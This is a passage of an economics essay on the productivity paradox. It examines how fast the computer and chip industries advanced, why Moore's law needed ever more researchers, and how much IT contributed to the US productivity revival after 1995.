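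Oliner and Sichel report that after BEA revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon's figure for the computer industry's productivity growth in 1972–95 became 25.1 percent a year, with computers at 0.9 percent of nonfarm business output. The industry therefore contributed about 0.23 points a year to labor productivity growth. At the same weight, the earlier figure of 17.8 percent would have given 0.16 points, so a difference of more than 7 points in the industry's growth rate changes the total by only 0.07 points.

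Gordon's 25.1 percent is growth in labor productivity, which includes capital deepening, while Oliner and Sichel's 11.6 percent is growth in MFP, which does not. Gordon also counted the whole value of finished computers, so his figure includes gains from better chips. Including those gains in Oliner and Sichel's estimates, by dividing their combined 0.17 points by computer makers' weight of 1.0 percent, gives MFP growth of about 17 percent a year. "Tens of percent a year" fairly describes growth in output per hour in computer making and in MFP in chip making, but MFP growth in computer making alone was closer to 12 percent.

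Gordon's figures also show that one small industry, computers, accounted for all of the acceleration in durable goods manufacturing. Output per hour in durables grew 2.32 percent a year in 1950–72 and 3.05 percent in 1972–95. Without computers, growth fell from 2.23 to 1.88 percent.

### Manufacturing and everything else

Baily and Gordon had found the same pattern in 1988, using official industry data. From 1979 to 1987, output per hour grew 3.39 percent a year in manufacturing and 0.33 percent in the rest of nonfarm business. Multifactor productivity grew 2.56 percent a year in manufacturing and fell 0.28 percent a year elsewhere.

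| Growth in output per hour, percent per year | 1948–73 | 1973–79 | 1979–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonelectrical machinery (includes computers) | 2.03 | 0.70 | 11.54 |
| Other durable goods | 2.56 | 1.12 | 2.09 |
| Nondurable goods | 3.40 | 1.90 | 2.13 |
| Nonfarm business outside manufacturing | 2.32 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Productivity growth in the rest of manufacturing recovered somewhat after 1979 but remained slower than before 1973. In nonelectrical machinery, it was more than five times as fast as before 1973. Leaving out this industry group lowered Baily and Gordon's figure for growth in output per hour across all business in 1979–87 from 1.30 to 0.94 percent a year.

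That 0.36-point difference is larger than any of the contributions above, but it is probably too high as an estimate of what computers contributed. Nonelectrical machinery is a much bigger group than computer making, and these figures are for labor productivity, not MFP. The official data of the time also valued output at 1982 prices, which gave computers too much weight in later years.

The boom supposedly began in the early 1970s, but the table shows machinery productivity growing only 0.70 percent a year in 1973–79. Issues in Science and Technology reports that MFP in the "computer-producing sector" fell in those years, then grew 2.2 percent a year in 1979–91. That sector produced a little under 3 percent of private GDP, far more than computers alone, so it presumably included a lot of other machinery. Computers were a small part of such a group in the 1970s, and 1982 prices made them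 look smaller still. The group's average could easily have hidden fast progress in computers, but the industry data do not independently confirm that the boom was under way before 1979, and the evidence for the 1970s comes almost entirely from prices.

The article does confirm the dilution. It attributes about a third of the whole economy's MFP growth in the 1980s to this one sector.

Some economists doubted the manufacturing revival itself. Denison thought it suspicious that manufacturing and the rest of the economy had suddenly diverged after growing at fairly similar rates. Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute argued that BEA's lack of import prices had inflated the figures, because many manufacturers were switching to cheaper foreign parts.

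Baily and Gordon thought Mishel had a good case for 1979–85, but they did not expect corrections to eliminate the revival. They report that BEA responded to critics by comparing its figures with the Federal Reserve's separate index of manufacturing production, which grew 3.0 percent a year in 1972–85, against 2.7 percent for BEA's measure. BEA conceded that the alternative data showed a little less growth than its own after 1979 and a little more before. Mishel may therefore have been right about the size of the revival. His criticism applies less to the product-level estimates, which are based on computer spending and prices and do not depend on BEA's figures for manufacturers' value added.

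### Whether shrinking profits could explain the falling prices

When a price falls by more than cheaper inputs can explain, the dual method counts the difference as MFP growth. But a price can also fall because sellers accept lower profits, for example when demand is weak. The method therefore overstates productivity growth when profit margins shrink and understates it when they widen.

Oliner and Sichel considered whether weak demand was the main cause of the unusually fast fall in chip prices in the late 1990s, when economic crises in Asia and Latin America had probably reduced demand. If it had been, chip makers' margins should have narrowed. They found that net income at Intel, the world's largest chip maker, instead rose from an average of 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. Intel's costs must therefore have fallen even faster than its prices.

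They rightly called this evidence "far from definitive". Intel is one company, known for its processors, so we can learn little from its margins about makers of memory chips, who faced different competitors. The test also does not cover 1974–90, the main period of the paradox.

Falling profit margins are less of a concern over that longer period. If chip makers' profits had fallen from 50 percent of sales to zero, that would have halved chip prices, a fall of 69 points on the logarithmic scale, or about 4 points a year over 17 years. Chip makers' MFP growth would still have been about 27 percent a year. Chip prices also kept falling for decades, which shrinking margins alone could not have caused.

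The same collapse in margins over five years would account for 14 points a year, more than half of the 22.7 percent estimated for 1991–95. Estimates for short periods are therefore much less reliable. Demand can easily distort the timing of the boom, though it cannot explain the whole boom.

A second source of error is the assumption that wages and capital costs rose at the same rate in every industry. Oliner and Sichel point out that being off by a couple of percentage points would hardly matter when chip prices were falling more than 25 percent a year.

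Neither error would change the total. If half of the two industries' measured growth had really been shrinking margins, they would have contributed 0.10 points in 1974–90 and all other industries 0.30, and total MFP growth would still have been 0.40 percent.

### What this establishes for claim 1

Claim 1 was that a producing sector can advance very fast while national productivity figures stay flat. The computer and chip industries did this for about two decades, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an exact estimate of their growth. Even if their MFP had doubled every year, at their 1974–90 weights they would have added about 0.9 percentage points to annual MFP growth instead of 0.20. Total MFP growth would have been about 1.1 percent a year, still below the 1.68 percent that Baily and Gordon give for 1948–73. Economists would probably have noticed the improvement but still asked why productivity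 growth was so much slower than before 1973.

A boom like this can go unnoticed in the total only while the producing sector is small. At a weight of 10 percent, the same doubling would add almost 7 points a year, which would be obvious. The total also stayed flat because productivity in the other 99 percent of the economy was growing slowly. The boom did not cause that slow growth and was too small to offset it.

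Once BEA had adopted the hedonic index, anyone could see the boom in the data on computer prices or on the machinery industry's productivity. To find out whether a small producing sector is advancing quickly, one has to measure the sector itself.

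## Why chips kept improving: research effort, product cycles and computers that design chips

Chip makers' MFP rose about 190-fold from 1974 to 1990, largely because they learned to make smaller transistors. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip holds many of them on one piece of silicon. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly over these decades, so halving the area of a transistor nearly halved the cost of making it.

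### Moore's law and the cost of a transistor

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who then worked at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. From the mid-1970s on, the number on memory chips doubled about every 18 months. People use "Moore's law" for all three rates. Intel's first processor, sold in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Jorgenson calculates this as growth of 34 percent a year, or a doubling about every two years.

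Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, shows how this lowered costs by splitting the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ number of transistors)

"Good" silicon is the area taken up by working chips. The second part, the area of each transistor, fell with each new technology node, a generation of equipment and materials for printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. Each node cut the smallest dimension a factory could reliably print by about 30 percent. Transistors shrank in both length and width, so their area fell to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half.

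The cost per square centimeter of working chips was nearly constant in the long run. Processing a square centimeter of silicon cost 5.5 percent more each year from 1983 to 1998, but the share of chips that worked also rose, and the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which cost less to process per square centimeter.

If processing costs $10 per square centimeter and a million transistors fit in that space, a thousand transistors cost one cent. If the next node fits two million in the same space and the processing cost rises to $10.50, a thousand transistors cost 0.525 cents, or 47.5 percent less.

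If processing costs stay constant and a new node arrives every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, the cost of a transistor falls 21 percent a year. Dulberger's indexes for memory chips fell about 32 percent a year in 1977–88. Shrinking transistors alone would account for about three-fifths of that decline on a logarithmic scale. Flamm attributes the rest of such declines partly to better circuit design, which packed transistors and wiring more tightly. Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, which made chips more valuable to buyers as well as cheaper to make.

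### Eighteen times as many researchers

Nothing in physics makes transistors shrink on schedule. Companies had to develop each node, and the work took more and more people.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how many researchers it took to keep chips improving. They used the growth in transistors per chip as the output of chip research and treated it as a constant 35 percent a year since 1971. For the input, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world, then divided the total by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as salaries, and it counts a less able researcher, who earns less, as less than one person. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung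 research many things besides chips, so the study used their patents to estimate how much of their spending went to semiconductors.

By 2014, research effort was 18 times its 1971 level, but chips were improving no faster. Research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, had therefore fallen by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version of the paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

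The factor depends on which research spending is counted. Counting only the part of each firm's research linked to semiconductors by its patents gives a factor of 8, and a broader definition gives 26. For Intel alone the factor was 347, mostly because Intel grew from a start-up that did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

The more serious risk is that the data miss research done in the early 1970s by companies that have since disappeared. Bloom and colleagues tried to include such firms, including Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Even if they had missed half of the research done in 1971, research effort would still have risen ninefold.

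Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* By its count, chips are now 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes far more researchers than the first did. The objection is reasonable, and the paper partly concedes it by suggesting "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" as a more accurate title. In absolute terms, a researcher in 2014 added vastly more transistors to a chip than one in 1971. But MFP growth is a percentage, so explaining the boom requires looking at the effort needed for a given percentage gain.

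### A formula for steady progress

Economists describe this relationship with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, here transistors per chip, *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever.

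For growth to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. Therefore:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of S

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main estimates. On that assumption, research productivity fell about 7 percent a year while transistor counts rose 35 percent, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count cut research productivity by about 13 percent (2^−0.2 is 0.87), so the next doubling took about 15 percent more researchers to achieve in the same time. Over the roughly 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, that compounds to about 20 times as many researchers. The small difference from 18 comes from rounding.

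The formula also shows what would have happened if the industry had never hired more researchers. The table starts from logarithmic growth of 35 percent a year and sets β at 0.2.

| Years from start | Transistors per chip, constant effort | Growth rate by then (%) | Transistors per chip, effort growing 7% a year | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 | 33 | 2 |
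| 20 | 80 | 15 | 1,100 | 4 |
| 40 | 790 | 9 | 1.2 million | 16 |

With constant effort, progress would have slowed a great deal but not stopped.

A β of 0.2 is the lowest that Bloom and colleagues report for any field, apart from one estimate for cotton in which research got easier. Their estimate for the American economy as a whole is 3.4. Even so, research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, because research effort grew faster in chips. If effort grows 7 percent a year, the formula gives 35 percent annual progress when β is 0.2 and about 2 percent when β is 3.4.

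I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because β depends on how we measure progress. If we measured chips by transistor width instead of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, progress would be half as fast and β would double to 0.4, which is still far below 3.4.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers because demand for better chips was growing so fast. Flamm also thinks the expanding computer market drove the development of new manufacturing technology. The boom in the producing sector therefore depended on buyers in other sectors, even while those buyers saw little productivity growth.

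### From a three-year cycle to a two-year one

In the mid-1990s, the time between nodes shortened from about three years to two. Jorgenson dates the change to 1995 and says it made chip prices suddenly fall faster. Prices of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, began to fall by more than 90 percent a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 60 percent in ordinary terms. In a shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, he attributes the faster cycle to "intensifying competition" and warns that it may be temporary. He also reports there that computer prices fell 15.8 percent a year in 1990–95 and 32.1 percent a year in 1995–99.

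Flamm's explanation puts more weight on cooperation. A new node needs new optics, materials, machines and software, made by different companies, and none is much use until the others are ready. In the early 1990s, SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared road map that set out what each supplier needed to deliver and when. The road map was meant to bring in new manufacturing technology faster and so help American firms compete. It later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). These explanations are compatible, since competing firms had a reason to hurry and could use the road map to coordinate their work.

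Part of the acceleration was Intel catching up. Intel left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 it was three years behind the memory makers in adopting new nodes. It then adopted a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and caught up in 1997. But Intel kept up the two-year pace until 2014, so catching up can't explain most of the acceleration. The date of the industry's move to a two-year pace is also disputed. Early road maps put it at 1995 and those after 2004 put it at 1998, although Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s persuasive.

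The shorter cycle explains only part of the faster fall in prices. Halving the cost of a transistor every two years instead of every three raises the annual fall from 21 percent to almost 30 percent, far short of 60. Shrinking profit margins don't explain the rest either. Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, cite work by Ana Aizcorbe in which Intel's processor prices fell 24.5 percent a quarter in 1993–99, and still fell 21 percent a quarter after she adjusted for changes in Intel's margins. A more likely reason is that processors were getting much faster as well as cheaper to make. Flamm finds that the speed of Intel's desktop processors on one standard set of tests rose about 58 percent a year between 1995 and 2000.

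Oliner and Sichel did not expect this pace to last. In their cautious scenario for the decade after 2001, progress in chip technology slowed to its historical rate, and in their optimistic one it slowed half as much.

### Computers that design chips

Flamm calls the chip industry's research feedback loop "self-reinforcing". Cheaper computing lowered the cost of modeling circuits, materials and optical systems, which in turn lowered the cost of the next generation of chips. The best measurements of the loop are for circuit design.

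An engineer designing a chip in the 1990s typically started by writing a description of how data should move through it at each tick of its clock. Logic synthesis software turned the description into a network of gates, small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. Place-and-route software then decided where to put the gates and how to wire them together. Before anyone paid to manufacture the chip, engineers used simulation and other verification software to check that it would work as intended.

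ITRS's *Design* (2001) includes estimates by the research firm Gartner/Dataquest of how much one designer could do in a year and how much each improvement in method contributed.

| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | In-house place-and-route | 5,550 | 38.9 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who take a block through every stage | 9,090 | 63.6 |
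| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 340 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 38.9 |
| 2001 | Integrated set of design tools | 91,000 | 63.6 |

Designing a million logic gates took 250 person-years in 1990 and 11 in 2001. Output per designer rose 32.8 percent a year, about as fast as productivity in chip manufacturing.

The biggest single gain came from reusing existing blocks of circuitry, not from faster computers. On a logarithmic scale, reuse accounts for about 58 percent of the total gain, and place-and-route and the integrated tools for only about 26 percent. Reuse needs software too, so the division is not clean, but computers designing chips account for well under half of the total.

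The estimates are also rough. Gains of 38.9 and 63.6 percent each appear twice, which makes me doubt that Gartner/Dataquest measured every step separately. A Japanese industry group put output at 360,000 gates per designer in 1999, about six times the Gartner/Dataquest figure for that year. The series begins in 1990, so it covers only the last few years of the Solow paradox.

ITRS used these figures to estimate what design would have cost without the improvements. Its example is a low-power chip with three million gates for a handheld computer. Designing it would take about 33 designer-years at the 2001 rate and 750 at the 1990 rate. An engineer and the software they used cost roughly $460,000 a year in 2001, so the design would cost about $15 million, compared with $342 million using 1990 methods.

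The comparison restates the 23-fold gain in designers' output in dollars. The $327 million difference isn't a saving, because few companies would have paid $342 million to design such a chip, and without better methods they would have made simpler ones, as ITRS recognizes. The comparison is good evidence that chips of that complexity would have been impractical without better design methods, but it doesn't measure how much those methods sped up the industry's progress.

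### Why the loop did not run away

Better chips lead to better tools, which lead to better chips, and this loop could in principle make progress faster and faster. In the chip industry, progress instead stayed close to a steady exponential for decades and then slowed.

Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 helps to explain this because it already includes the help researchers got from computers. Their measure of effort is research spending divided by a wage, whatever the money buys, so a tool that lets one engineer do the work of twenty appears in their data as higher research productivity. Research productivity fell anyway, which means the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. If the tools had kept pace, β would have been zero, and the number of researchers needed in 1971 would still have been enough in 2014. If the tools had improved faster than the problems got harder, β would have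 been negative, and progress would have accelerated with no extra researchers. The same function applies to AI research, with AI systems supplying some of the effort.

Design was also only part of the work. ITRS complained in 2001 that investment in manufacturing technology "has by far dominated" investment in design technology. If design had been a fifth of all research effort, a made-up but plausible share, then a 23-fold gain in designers' output would have cut the total effort needed by 19 percent, and even infinitely fast design would have cut it by only 20 percent.

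The tools did not take over all of the design work either. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many people checking the design as creating it. A faulty chip meant paying for another round of manufacturing. Many design problems, such as finding the shortest total length of wire, are also too hard for any computer to solve exactly at full size, so the software has to use good approximations. The problems grew along with the computers, because each generation had to help design chips much more complex than its own. ITRS reports that the data describing the largest chips exceeded what the testing software could handle, so engineers had to split designs into pieces.

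As a result, designers fell behind the factories. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, which made it 45 times larger over the 11 years to 2001, while designers' output grew 23-fold. A team that wanted to fill the largest possible chip with newly designed logic would have needed about twice as many people in 2001 as in 1990. Chip makers could avoid this by using more memory, which repeats one simple circuit many times, or by reusing old blocks. The industry called the difference the design productivity gap, and an edition of the ITRS from about 2009 still reported it. That edition nevertheless estimated hardware design costs at $15.7 million, almost the same as in 2001, so better tools were at least keeping costs from rising much. Other estimates are much less favorable, including one by Gartner, cited by Flamm, in which the cost of designing an advanced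 chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. The two series probably cover different chips and different parts of the work, so I wouldn't try to reconcile them.

Finally, better chips required new factories and equipment. Photolithography, the printing of patterns with light, limited how fast the whole industry could improve. New equipment had to be developed, tested and installed. Computers helped with much of this work, but better design software could not make a factory print smaller features than its equipment allowed. Companies also had to recover the money they spent on equipment. SEMATECH's rule of thumb was that a factory could move to a new node at most twice before it should be closed.

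The slowdown after 2000 is further evidence that the loop was weak, because engineers had far more computing power in 2014 than in 1995, yet new nodes were taking longer to arrive. Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips ran too hot. Flamm estimates that annual gains in the speed of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests fell from about 58 percent in 1995–2000 to 33 percent in 2000–04 and 17 percent in 2005–16. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and Intel's next node came about five years later. Cost trends are less clear. By Intel's own figures, the cost of a transistor was still falling 22 percent a year in 2012–14, but several companies that bought their chips from outside factories complained that their costs per transistor had stopped falling or had risen.

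## How the gains reached other industries after 1995, and how large they were

Computer makers' progress could raise national productivity through other industries as well as through their own MFP growth. As computers got cheaper, firms in other industries bought more of them. This capital deepening accounted for most of what computers added to growth in the industries that used them, both in the flat years and in the revival that followed.

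### More computers for each hour of work

Computers' contribution to labor productivity growth is:

contribution = computers' share of income × (growth in the stock of computers − growth in hours worked)

Growth in the stock is growth at constant quality, and the income share is the part of all business income that computers earn for their owners. Nobody can observe it directly, so Oliner and Sichel followed the Bureau of Labor Statistics and worked out what computers would have to earn to be worth buying:

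income share = (return on capital + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of the stock ÷ total income

In 1997, a personal computer had to earn about 68 percent of its price each year to cover a return on capital of about 4 percent, depreciation of about 30 percent and a 34 percent fall in price. A $2,000 machine therefore had to bring in about $1,360 a year. A building that keeps its value needs to earn little more than the 4 percent return on capital.

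Computer hardware added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth in 1974–90. Hardware's share of income rose from 1.0 percent in that period to 1.4 percent in 1991–95, but the hardware stock grew only 17.5 percent a year, little more than half as fast as before, so its contribution to growth stayed about the same. In 1996–99 the share was 1.8 percent, the stock grew 36 percent a year, and hardware added 0.6 points. With software and communications equipment included, information technology (IT) capital added about half a point a year to output growth before 1996 and 1.1 points afterward.

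This method assumes that computers were worth their cost. If firms had wasted half their computer budgets, the calculated contribution of computers would be the same, and the waste would appear as lower MFP growth in those firms. The result is therefore what computers should have added if firms invested sensibly, and other evidence is needed to show whether they did.

Estimates also vary with the assumptions. Karl Whelan put hardware's contribution at 0.82 percentage points a year in 1996–98, partly because he assumed that old machines stay fully productive until their owners scrap them. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figure was 0.36, because they measured a broader economy and assumed a delay before new equipment becomes productive. Michael Kiley estimated that computers had subtracted about 0.3 points a year since the mid-1970s. In his model, installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and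 the benefits would outweigh the disruption only once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated this disruption, since his model implies that spending on support and upkeep would drop sharply after the boom, while even mature systems need a lot of both.

### The speed-up of the late 1990s

Growth in output per hour rose from 1.61 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.66 percent in 1996–99, an increase that Oliner and Sichel divided by source.

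| Source of the speed-up | Points per year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour of work | 0.46 |
| MFP in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| MFP in making other chips | 0.11 |
| MFP in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour | 0.04 |
| Workers' skills | −0.13 |
| Total | 1.05 |

Using IT and producing computers together account for about two-thirds of the speed-up, or nearly four-fifths if all chips are included. Computer and chip makers improved faster than before, helped by the shorter product cycle, and the resulting price cuts led other firms to buy more equipment. The 0.46 points from IT use are therefore also a result of the makers' progress. Only the 0.32 points of MFP growth in the rest of business could reflect other firms getting better at what they did.

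Online commerce was too small to explain that part. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales for 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output. Spread over four years, that was well under 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Gordon's rival reading

Gordon argued in 1999 that the industries using computers had gained nothing. In the data he had, growth in output per hour rose from 1.13 percent a year in 1972–95 to 2.15 percent between late 1995 and early 1999, and he attributed the whole increase to three factors.

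Part of the speed-up in productivity growth after 1995 came from changes in the statistics. Better methods had lowered measured consumer price inflation by about 0.65 percentage points a year. Statisticians use consumer prices to deflate 57 percent of business output, so measured productivity growth rose by about 0.37 points, though actual productivity growth had not changed. A new price index for medical care added another 0.10 points. Some of this increase came before late 1995, so the changes in the statistics account for 0.43 points of the speed-up.

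Gordon also allowed for the business cycle. When output grows faster than usual, employers do not add hours at the same pace, so output per hour rises for a while. This effect and the new price methods were enough to explain the entire rise of about 0.7 percentage points in productivity growth outside durable goods manufacturing. Within durable goods, the whole improvement came from computers. That left no underlying speed-up in the 99 percent of the economy that did not make computers.

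Gordon redid his calculation after the October 1999 revision of the national accounts. According to Oliner and Sichel, his estimate of the underlying speed-up in productivity growth rose from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Computer makers still accounted for 0.3 points (1.5 percent of output × 35.1 percent growth, minus 0.9 percent × 25.1 percent). The other 0.2 points had to come from outside computer manufacturing, so even by his own method, computer production no longer explained the whole speed-up, as he had claimed.

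Gordon's estimate for the production of computers and the chips in them was close to Oliner and Sichel's, which was 0.26 percentage points. They still disagreed about the business cycle, whose effect Oliner and Sichel had not tried to remove. Gordon's inference also has a gap, because even if productivity growth outside computer making had not changed, computers could have been adding more to it than before while something else added less.

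### Which industries sped up

If using computers raised productivity, the industries that used them most should have sped up most. In 2001, Stiroh tested this in *Investing in Information Technology* with data on 61 industries. He ranked them by the share of their capital that was IT in 1995, before the speed-up, to reduce the risk that fast growth had caused the IT spending.

| Growth in output per worker, percent per year | 1987–95 | 1995–99 | Change |
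|---|---|---|---|
| 2 industries that make IT | 8.5 | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| 26 industries that use much IT | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 29 other industries | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Stiroh (2002), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, traced virtually all of the national speed-up in productivity growth after 1995 to industries that made IT or used it heavily. When he weighted industries by employment, growth rose by 3.7 percentage points in industries that made IT, 1.4 points in those that used it heavily and 0.1 points in the rest. The revival was not confined to a few industries, as growth rose in 38 of the 61 he studied.

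Stiroh's result is the best evidence against Gordon's view. A strong economy lifts productivity in many industries, so, as Stiroh pointed out, the business cycle could explain his result only if it favored the industries with the most computers. The result doesn't show that computers alone were responsible, because firms that bought many of them often retrained staff and reorganized work too. Some of the largest measured gains were in finance, for instance among securities brokers, where the official measure of output is questionable.

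*Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) also found this pattern in later data. Between 1988–95 and 1995–2005, productivity growth rose 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points more in industries that had used IT heavily in 1995 than in others. However, IT use explained only a small part of the differences between industries.

### A second surge, and the end of the revival

Technology stocks collapsed in 2000, firms cut their spending on IT, and a recession followed in 2001. Productivity growth then rose, though economists who credited IT with the revival had expected a decline.

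| Percentage points per year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| – from more IT capital per hour | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| – from MFP of IT producers | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| – from MFP of everyone else | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| – from all other sources | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

These figures come from Oliner and colleagues, who count software and communications equipment makers among IT producers. IT's total contribution fell from 1.84 to 1.12 points after 2000, while MFP growth in the rest of business more than tripled. Oliner and colleagues also cite evidence that chip makers' profit margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so the 0.75 points for IT producers in 1995–2000 are probably somewhat too high and the 0.36 for the rest of business too low.

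Productivity growth did not speed up more after 2000 in industries that had more IT that year, which suggests that the surge was not a delayed reward for the computers bought in the 1990s. Falling profits were a better predictor of faster productivity growth. Oliner and colleagues split industries by how their profits, as a share of value added, had changed between 1997 and 2001. In the half that did worse, hours grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in 2001–04 than in the other half, and output per hour grew about 3 points faster. This fits the view, which Gordon also held, that firms under pressure cut staff and costs, and the gains from such cuts mostly come once.

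The revival ended in the mid-2000s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, report that American labor productivity grew an average of 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3 percent in 2005–16. Growth also fell in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data, and the slowdown seems to have begun before the 2008 financial crisis. Wang and Pearson, in *Productivity in the Slow Lane?*, found that both the rise and the fall in multifactor productivity (MFP) growth were widespread across American industries. In 2007, Oliner and colleagues had estimated that labor productivity would probably grow about 2.25 percent a year, with a wide margin of error.

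### Why the flat years were flat

There are three main explanations for why computers did so little to raise the national productivity figures before 1995, and they differ on how much the industries that used computers were actually gaining.

In Oliner and Sichel's view, the gains were real, but computers were too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. IT as a whole, counting both its use and its production, still contributed 0.74 percentage points a year in 1973–95, half of all growth in output per hour. The explanation also fits the timing of the revival, since growth picked up when computers' income share and the growth of the computer stock were both high. It doesn't explain the slowdown itself, but that began when there was too little computer capital to affect growth much either way.

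Computers may have raised output in ways that official statistics did not capture. Griliches observed that the economy was moving toward industries whose output is hard to measure, such as construction, finance and most services. IT also made up a larger share of capital in finance and services than in durable-goods manufacturing. Nordhaus (2002) estimated in *Productivity Growth and the New Economy* that the share of GDP from industries with well-measured output fell from 68 percent in 1948 to 57 percent in 1977 and 50 percent in 2000.

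The shift toward badly measured industries is too small to explain the slowdown. Suppose official figures understated growth in those industries by 2 points every year. As the industries grew from 32 to 50 percent of GDP, the error in total growth would have risen by 0.36 points, from 0.64 to 1.00. To produce a slowdown of 1.6 points, the understatement would have to be about 9 points a year. Growth outside the producing sector may have been much higher than the statistics recorded, but most of that error would have existed before 1973 too. Errors that got worse after 1973 could explain more, but Baily and Gordon estimated that measurement error accounted for at most about a third of the slowdown.

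The revival, at least, did not come from bad measurement, because it also appeared in Nordhaus's well-measured industries. Output per hour there grew 2.0 percent a year in 1977–89, 1.9 percent in 1989–95 and 3.3 percent in 1995–2000.

Paul David thought the gains from computers would come late because users had to reorganize first, as they had with electric motors. Factories at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given machines their own motors and rebuilt factories around the flow of work.

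Brynjolfsson and colleagues favor this kind of explanation for AI and say measured productivity follows a J-curve, dipping before it rises. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for a year to redesign its work around new software. Statisticians count those workers' hours but not the redesign, so measured output per hour falls 10 percent, although the firm has built something valuable. Later the redesign raises output, and measured productivity grows faster than the firm's true efficiency because statisticians do not count the redesign as an input.

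Oliner and colleagues estimated how large this effect was by adding unmeasured investment of this kind to the national figures.

| Growth in output per hour, percent per year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published data | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| With unmeasured investment included | 1.58 | 2.95 | 2.43 |

Adjusting for unmeasured investment moves the peak of the revival to the late 1990s, when firms were investing most, and makes the later surge look less impressive. But it adds only 0.11 points a year to growth in the flat period. The model assumes that unmeasured investment rises and falls with IT capital, so it could miss a long reorganization that happened at a different time. But a separate series that other researchers built from spending data also shows unmeasured investment growing fastest in the late 1990s. There is little sign of unmeasured investment in the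 1970s and 1980s large enough to explain the paradox.

Of the three explanations for why computers contributed little, the best supported is that there were too few of them. Reorganization probably delayed some gains, and some output went unmeasured. But a hidden boom in the industries that used computers in 1973–95, comparable to the one among computer and chip makers, doesn't fit the evidence.

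### How large the payoff was

Oliner and Sichel estimate that between 1974 and 1995, multifactor productivity rose about 600-fold in chip making and about 13-fold in computer making. For about a decade afterward, output per hour across the economy grew roughly one percentage point a year faster than before. If it had kept growing at its 1973–95 rate, it would have been about 13 percent lower in 2006. The rise in IT's contribution to growth accounts for a gain of about 8 percent in output per hour.

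The gains were worth a lot of money, but productivity grew only about as fast as it had during the postwar boom. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose about 2.7 percent a year in 1995–2006, the best years of the computer age, and 2.6 percent a year in 1950–73.

The reason lies in how buyers responded to falling prices. The elasticity of substitution measures how far they shift toward something when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 1, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computers raises the relative quantity people buy by 1 percent, and the share of spending that goes to computers does not change. More precisely:

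growth in (computer spending ÷ other spending) = (elasticity − 1) × yearly fall in the relative price

The table shows what this means for an industry that starts with 1 percent of output and whose relative price falls 17 percent a year on a logarithmic scale. That rate is close to computer makers' MFP growth in 1974–90 when their chips are included.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of output after 20 years (%) | Contribution to MFP growth by then (points per year) |
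|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
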